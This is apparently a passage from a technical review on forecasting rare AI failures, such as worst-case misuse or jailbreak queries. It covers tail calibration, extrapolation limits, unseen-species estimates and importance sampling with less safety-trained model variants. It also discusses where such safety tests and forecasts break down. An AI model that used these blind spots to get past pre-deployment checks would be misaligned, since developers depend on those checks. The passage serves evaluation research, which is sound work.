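Neither check is enough alone. If a forecaster states one tenth of the true probability at every high threshold, the ratio G(y)/G(t) is still correct, so the severity check passes even though exceedances are ten times as common as forecast. The frequency can be right on average even when the forecaster assigns high risks to the wrong cases, for example by expecting trouble from one group of models when it comes from another. The outcomes above t would then come mostly from models with low forecasts and be far more severe than those forecasts predicted. If the forecaster issues the same distribution for every case,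 checking the frequency at all high thresholds is sufficient.

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the tail. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 European weather stations. They corrected a weather model's output using either a logistic distribution or a generalized extreme value distribution. Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall, and the logistic version was about 1% more accurate on a standard score. But the logistic version's tail was much too light, while the extreme value version's tail was about right.

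Even the better version failed some of the formal tests. The severity test gave p-values of 0.00 at 5 mm of rain and 0.01 at 10 mm, and the frequency test gave 0.04 at 15 mm. These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat nearby stations as independent. About 400 outcomes exceeded the 15 mm threshold, which is roughly the 99.5th percentile. A developer with 20 backtests would expect only one outcome above a correct 95% limit, which is too few to check severity.

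### Training for the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to correct tail forecasts during training. They forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations with a linear model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a generative network that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. With ordinary training, none of the three, including the more flexible networks, gave reliable forecasts above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile.

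They also trained 100 copies of each network with different random starting points. The copies had almost the same overall accuracy and calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. A developer who picks a forecasting model by its average score could therefore get good or bad tail calibration by chance.

Wessel and colleagues then tried two changes to the training objective. One added a penalty for tail miscalibration, and the other gave extra weight to accuracy above the threshold. The table shows the change in measured miscalibration on new data for each, so negative figures are improvements.

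| Model | Tail penalty: tail | Tail penalty: overall | Extra weight: tail | Extra weight: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −65% | +187% | −45% | +14% |
| Neural network | −2% | +16% | −49% | −10% |
| Generative network | −57% | +42% | −49% | −1% |

The penalty made overall calibration worse in all three cases. The 187% increase was for the linear model, whose overall miscalibration was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Putting extra weight on the tail gave more consistent gains and harmed overall calibration less. Both methods need many observed exceedances. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher thresholds but had too little data, so their results concern extremes within the observed range.

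### Measured coverage

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network that takes a language model's accuracy on a task during the first 20% of a training run and forecasts its accuracy for the rest, so R reaches 5. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the measured accuracies. For a version given only past accuracies, without the model's losses on individual words, the figure was 74.6%.

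Both figures are close to 80%, but each is pooled over all distances, tasks and kinds of run, including new model families. Good coverage for near forecasts could therefore hide poor coverage for distant ones, and the figures don't show whether the missed outcomes fell above or below the intervals. Successive measurements from one run also tend to fall outside their intervals together, so there are far fewer independent tests than measurements.

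Cai and colleagues report that nearly all the scores fell inside the 95% intervals from their latent-variable model of benchmark scores. The test covered about ten held-out models on up to 12 benchmarks each. With 120 scores, correct intervals would miss about six, so "nearly all" could describe either correct intervals or ones that are too wide. Most intervals were narrow, but those for two reasoning benchmarks were much wider. The fitted data included smaller models from the same families, and several of the held-out models were base and fine-tuned versions of each other. The result therefore supports forecasts for the next model in a known family more than for a new family.

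Both studies forecast average accuracy rather than rare failures. Jones and colleagues come closer. They found that 72% of misuse outcomes were within a factor of ten of the forecast, but they hadn't stated a probability for that range beforehand, so the result doesn't test whether forecasters can state such probabilities correctly.

The rainfall study by Garavaglia and colleagues tested stated probabilities for extremes, and the held-out maxima exceeded its limits more often than they should have. A similar test for AI failures would need many separate behaviours or pools of prompts. With 50 independent behaviours or pools at a given extrapolation ratio, a developer would have a 78% chance of noticing that intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes cover only 85%. Each additional ratio would need about another 50 tests.

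## How far beyond the data a forecast remains informative

An interval with the right coverage can still be too wide to be useful. In the worked example, the widest class of tails gave an interval from 0.03 to nearly 1 for the worst query in a billion. A developer could have guessed that interval without running any tests. A forecast's useful horizon is the largest extrapolation ratio R at which it still improves on such a guess.

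A forecast can be informative because it has smaller errors than a simple baseline, or because its interval is narrow enough to change a decision. It may meet only one of these criteria.

In the misuse tests by Jones and colleagues, with 1,000 queries for fitting, the straight line's error was 37% smaller than the log-normal baseline's at R = 10 and 44% smaller at R = 80. The line's advantage grew with distance because the baseline's error grew faster. With 100 queries, the line was about 2% worse than the baseline at R = 100. Judged against this baseline, the forecasts from 1,000 queries were still informative at R = 80. But their mean error there was 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 27. If a forecast of 0.01 is off by that much, the true value could be 0.0004 or 0.27, and a developer would probably treat those risks very differently.

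If the forecast and the baseline are both a million times below any level that would worry the developer, either one is enough to make the decision, even if the forecast is no more accurate than the baseline.

### From an interval to a horizon

Suppose a developer will add a safeguard unless the worst query's elicitation probability is below some threshold. For a straight tail, the upper end of a 95% interval at ratio R is u + (σ + 1.96s) × log R. Here u is the score at the edge of the fit set, σ is the tail's scale and s is its standard error. If the threshold corresponds to a score τ, the upper end reaches it at

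R_max = exp[(τ − u)/(σ + 1.96s)].

Up to R_max, the whole interval lies below the threshold, so the developer can do without the safeguard. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives the ratio beyond which the whole interval lies above the threshold, so the developer should add the safeguard. Between these ratios, the interval includes the threshold, so the forecast isn't precise enough to determine whether the safeguard is needed.

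The table applies this to the worked example, with u = −1.53, σ = 0.176 and s = σ/3. It includes only the error in the slope.

| Threshold | Upper end reaches it at R = | Forecast reaches it at R = | Lower end reaches it at R = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 51 | 85,000 |
| 0.5 | 670 | 47,000 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 0.9 | 430,000 | 2 × 10⁹ | over 10²⁶ |

The fit set has 1,000 queries, so forecasting for a billion queries means R = 1,000,000. At that R, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.92. This is informative for a developer whose threshold is 0.1, because the whole interval is above it, but not for one whose threshold is 0.5, which lies inside it. How far beyond the data a forecast remains informative therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

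Better data would extend the horizon, R_max, but only up to a limit. For the 0.5 threshold, halving the standard error of the slope would raise R_max from 670 to about 3,300. Even a perfectly known slope would not raise it above 47,000, where the forecast itself crosses the threshold. Uncertainty about the shape of the tail lowers R_max. It falls to about 280 if the shape parameter could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05, and to about 64 if the range is −0.2 to 0.2.

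### What a developer can say without a curve

A developer who doesn't trust any curve can still use the count of failures. If 90,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3.3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This bound holds for a deployment of any size as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source, but its usefulness depends on how many failures the developer can accept. A deployment R times as large as the test could have up to about 3R failures on average, so if the developer can accept an average of K failures, the bound is useful up to R = K/3. For K = 30, that is 900,000 queries. For a billion queries, the bound allows about 33,000 failures.

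Some failures are so serious that a developer can't accept even one. Suppose the developer takes a clean test of m queries to mean that the next N will be clean too. If the failure rate is r, the chance of a clean test followed by at least one failure is

(1 − r)^m × [1 − (1 − r)^N].

This is small if r is tiny, because failures are unlikely in deployment, and if r is large, because the test would probably have caught one. The table gives its maximum over all possible rates r.

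| R = N/m | Highest chance of a clean test followed by a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 95% |

To keep this chance below 5% whatever the failure rate, the deployment can be at most about a seventh as large as the test. After a test of 90,000 queries with no failures, that is about 13,000 queries.

Using risk scores does not by itself let a forecast reach further beyond the data. If all the queries come from the same source, the chance that the highest of N new scores exceeds the highest of m tested scores is N/(N + m). The highest tested score is therefore a valid 95% upper limit only for deployments up to a nineteenth the size of the test, or 52 new queries after a test of 1,000. With the straight line, the same 1,000 queries supported a decision about 670,000 queries. Nearly all of that extra range comes from the assumption about the tail's shape.

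### Kinds of input not yet seen

A straight line can also fail because the fit set lacks a rare, risky kind of input. A developer might therefore want to know how many new kinds will appear in deployment. Statisticians call this the unseen species problem. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes its origin. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years.

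Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. If Φᵢ is the number of species caught exactly i times, and the new sample is R times as large as the old one, their estimate of the number of new species is

RΦ₁ − R²Φ₂ + R³Φ₃ − …

For R = 1, Corbet's counts give an estimate of 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. This method works for any distribution of species as long as R is at most 1. Above 1, the powers of R that multiply the counts grow rapidly. For four more years of trapping (R = 2), the same fifteen counts give 8,388 new species, and leaving out the last count changes the estimate to −188,220.

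Orlitsky and colleagues stabilized the formula by cutting it off at a random point and averaging over the possible cutoffs. They measured the error as a share of the number of new observations, since each one could be a new species. For a sample of n, the mean squared error is at most of the order of n^(−1/R) for any distribution. They also proved that no method can do better than n^(−c/R) in the worst case, for some constant c. For a given accuracy, the largest possible R therefore grows only in proportion to log n.

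The limit on R grows very slowly with sample size. If we ignore the constants and aim for a typical error of 10%, it is about 1.5 for a sample of a thousand, 3 for a million and 4.5 for a billion. A developer with a million test queries could forecast the number of new kinds among the next three million, but forecasting for the next billion would require R = 1,000, which is far beyond the limit. Always guessing that half of the new observations will be new species has a mean squared error of at most 1/4. Far enough beyond the limit, no method can guarantee much improvement on this guess for every distribution.

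Even within the limit, the guarantee may be too weak for AI testing. An error of 10% of three million queries is 300,000 kinds, which may be far more than the true number of new kinds. However, the limit applies to the worst possible distribution, and real prompts may be easier to forecast.

The share of traffic that belongs to unseen kinds of query is easier to estimate than the number of those kinds. Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011), in *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization*, make the same point about microbes, because a small fraction of an environment could contain a vast number of species. They predict the fraction of the environment that belongs to unsampled species, with exact prediction intervals that assume only that some species remain undiscovered. A simple estimate of this fraction is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If a million test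 queries included 600 kinds that appeared only once, about 0.06% of future queries, or 600,000 in a billion, would belong to kinds missing from the test. The estimate doesn't measure how risky those queries are.

It also depends on how the developer sorts prompts into kinds, and on the prompts arriving independently. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) extends several of the results to observations that arrive in groups, such as the animals seen on one day, but only if the groups are limited in size. In Eriksson's extreme example, all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none, and no forecast is possible. A popular new app that suddenly sends a model thousands of unfamiliar kinds of prompt would cause a similar problem.

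### How a curve buys distance

To forecast the number of new kinds beyond the log n limit, Eriksson follows earlier researchers in assuming that the frequencies of rare kinds follow a power law. If the sample contains S kinds, of which Φ₁ appear once, the exponent is approximately a = Φ₁/S, and the forecast is

new kinds ≈ S × [(1 + R)^a − 1].

If the million queries contain 2,000 kinds, 600 of them seen only once, then a = 0.3. The formula then gives about 13,900 new kinds in the next billion queries. It would give about 9,200 if a were 0.25 and about 20,400 if a were 0.35.

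For a sample of n, Eriksson estimates that the range that needs no curve ends at roughly R = log n, while the power-law range extends much farther, to roughly R = exp(n^(a/2)). With n = 1,000,000 and a = 0.3, these limits are about 14 and 2,800, though both are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Forecasting this far requires assuming that the power law continues among kinds far too rare to appear in a million queries. If only 1,000 kinds remained undiscovered, the forecast would be about 14 times too high, and the first million queries might look much the same. The method for risk scores similarly assumes that the straight line continues beyond the observed scores. Both methods also become more sensitive to an error in the fitted exponent or slope as log R grows.

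### The distances tested so far

How far researchers have successfully extrapolated depends heavily on the quantity they forecast. The table lists some of the longest-range tests described so far, with each study's own measure of error.

| Quantity | Study | R | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of larger models | *Predict before you train* | 113 (compute) | at most 0.66% |
| Worst misuse query | Jones and colleagues | 80 (queries) | 1.4 orders of magnitude on average |
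| Worst toxic prompt | Schwarzer and Niekum | 20 (prompts) | typically 1.1 to 2.6 orders of magnitude |
| Success rate after repeated attempts | Feng and colleagues | 10 (attempts) | 1.7 percentage points on average |
| Refusals in long contexts | Eliav | 4 (tokens) | up to 49 percentage points |
| School maths score of a larger model | Van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 (compute) | 13 percentage points with an ordinary curve |

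We can compare the first two rows on one scale because the loss is an average of −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer. The particle-physics forecasts had a mean error of 0.26%, or about 0.002 in −log p. An error of 1.4 orders of magnitude is about 3.3 in −log p, more than a thousand times larger, even though it occurred at a slightly smaller ratio.

The particle-physics forecast also clearly beats a forecast of no change. Its fitted curve gives a loss of about 0.84 for the best model within the largest budget used for fitting. The five held-out models had losses from 0.786 down to 0.758, so a no-change forecast would have missed by roughly 6% to 10%.

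Part of the difference comes from the quantity being forecast. Every input contributes to an average, while the straight line for a tail depends on about ten scores. The fitted ranges also differ. The particle-physics fit covered three orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast extended it by two more. The ten highest scores in a fit set cover about one order of magnitude of rarity, and the misuse tests extended the line by up to three. Using 1,000 queries to forecast for a billion would extend the line by six orders of magnitude.

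The ratio of 113 also overstates how far the particle-physics test extrapolated in the amount of training data. No model in the fit trained on more than a billion examples, and the held-out models trained on about three billion, so R for the amount of data was only about 3. The study tested a single cutoff, so it doesn't show how far beyond the fitted data the forecasts would start to fail.

### The argument for billions of queries

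Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the fit set, because running billions of queries to check a forecast would cost too much. They expect the method to work at that scale too, since a billion queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Their argument depends on four premises:

- the tail is straight in the range tested;
- it stays straight out to one query in a billion;
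- deployment brings no new kind of risky input;
- users keep sending the same mix of queries.

The assumption that the tail is straight within the tested range is partly true. When Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling answers, many of the extreme quantiles followed a straight line, but not all of them did. The forecasts for toxic prompts may have been low because the tail bends, because a kind of prompt was missing from the data, or both. A developer can check the assumption with a backtest on the behaviour in question instead of relying on results from other models.

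The forecast assumes that the trend stays straight. On a logarithmic scale, a billion queries is about three times as far from 1,000 as 90,000 is. A wrong slope would therefore cause about three times as much error at a billion queries as at 90,000, and a gentle bend would cause more than nine times as much.

In the worked example, the line forecasts 0.12 for the worst query in 90,000. Suppose a bend in the tail makes the true score there 0.1 higher than the line, so the true value is 0.15. A backtest would almost certainly miss this, because the worst query's score varies by much more than that between held-out sets. At one query in a billion, where the line forecasts 0.67, the same bend would make the true value about 0.85. A bend in the other direction would make it about 0.35.

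The assumption that the tail stays straight is easier to defend for a developer who scores a million queries, since a forecast for a billion then extrapolates by a factor of only 1,000. That is close to the largest factor Jones and colleagues tested. But their tests reached only one query in 90,000, so they don't show whether the tail is straight between one in a million and one in a billion.

**No new kind of input appears.** In the first section's example, one input in a hundred million is harmful. A test of a million inputs would include none of these 99% of the time, and the developer would need to test about 300 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

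Whether a forecast can predict this input's score depends on how the input relates to the others. It may be at the far end of a continuous range, in which many inputs are slightly risky and a few are very risky. The straight line is designed for that case, and in the worked example it gives an elicitation probability of 0.55 at one query in a hundred million, though no one has seen such a query. But the input may belong to a separate kind, such as an unusual format that the model handles badly. The million scores would then describe only the other kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores.

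This premise is hardest to defend at a billion queries, because the test data can't support it directly. The number of kinds seen only once in the test offers a partial check. If that number is high, many unseen kinds are probably still to come. If it is zero, the unseen kinds together make up a small share of the traffic, though a share of one in a hundred million could still go unnoticed.

The forecast assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of query, which Jones and colleagues didn't test. They suggest building the fit set from earlier usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that a trial can't capture changes over time. People who want a model to misbehave also learn from each other. If someone finds and shares a harmful prompt that made up one in a hundred million queries, it might come to make up one in 10,000. It would then appear a million times in ten billion queries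 instead of a hundred.

A developer can compare the highest scores in the test set with those from a trial release. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the comparison works only for the part of the tail that both sets cover, and that estimating the difference further out requires more assumptions.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also update their forecasts during deployment. A developer who refits the line each time the number of queries grows tenfold never needs to extrapolate beyond R = 10. New kinds of input and changes in use would enter the fit set as they appear. This makes the second, third and fourth premises much less demanding, but the developer must score large amounts of real traffic. Refitting also can't support a pre-release decision that covers the first billion queries, and it doesn't protect against serious harm caused by the first query of a new kind.

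### Checks that need fewer samples

A developer can study some rare events without waiting for them to occur at their natural rate. Importance sampling does this by drawing from a source that fails more often and giving each failure the weight

probability under the real source / probability under the sampling source.

The average of these weights, counting zero for each sample that isn't a failure, estimates the true failure rate without assuming any curve for the tail.

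Angell and colleagues estimated failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 for single queries, using 500 answers per query drawn from a less safe version of the model. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples from the model itself would contain no failures about 95% of the time. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, but this check is rough, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average. They also left out queries with no failures in those 10,000 samples, so the comparison barely tests estimates for the rarest failures. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too low for ordinary sampling to confirm.

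The method requires access to the model's weights, and its accuracy depends on the less safe version failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original fails in one way with probability 10⁻⁶ and in another with probability 10⁻⁵. If the less safe version often fails in the first way but almost never in the second, a thousand samples from it will probably contain only the first kind of failure. The estimate will then be about ten times too low, and the error won't be visible in the samples.

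Angell and colleagues' method finds rare answers to a given query, but a forecast over query volume is about rare queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, from the alignment research organisation ARC, studied rare queries using small language models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial sources of input. For each source, the researchers chose 256 outputs, each of which the model would produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs.

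One study compared two kinds of importance sampling with two methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolate its tail. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than both extrapolation methods. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a normal distribution, was barely better than always giving the same estimate. The researchers adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them, so the results don't show how accurate the raw estimates would be. The tests also covered only single-token outputs and inputs made of independently drawn words or characters.

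Extrapolation still has the advantage that it doesn't need to find any failures. Importance sampling has to find some, and in some cases no search can. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that produces a particular output. The probability of that output is nevertheless easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

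A developer could use importance sampling over inputs to check a tail forecast. In the worked example, the line implies that one query in 47 million has an elicitation probability above one half. If importance sampling gave one in a million instead, the developer would know that the line was wrong without running 47 million queries. But the weights depend on the probability of each input in real use, which nobody can calculate exactly. A second language model trained to imitate users could supply approximate probabilities, but it might leave out the same rare kinds of input that are missing from the fit set.

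The 2026 paper *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* presents a more general framework for generating rare outputs, estimating their probabilities and analysing the errors. Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they don't test safety failures.

Another approach is to mix the original model with a less safety-trained variant. At each word, the tester takes a weighted average of the two models' scores for every possible next word. The tester measures how often the mixture fails at weights where failures are common, then extends the trend to the original model alone. Suppose the mixture fails 30% of the time when the original model has 50% of the weight, 9.5% when it has 55%, and 3% when it has 60%. The failure rate falls tenfold for every ten percentage points of weight added to the original model,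 so the forecast for that model alone is three failures per million samples. With 1,000 samples at each weight, chance alone could make this forecast about five times too high or too low.

This is still an extrapolation from a curve, because the tester has to assume that the trend continues from 60% to 100%, where failures are too rare to check. The trend would also exclude any failure that only the original model makes. But the curve describes a different relationship from the one in a tail forecast, so the two methods are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

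Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately making severe failures more common may be dangerous even during testing, for example if an agent has access to real systems. Jones and colleagues note that searching directly for the worst inputs can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.
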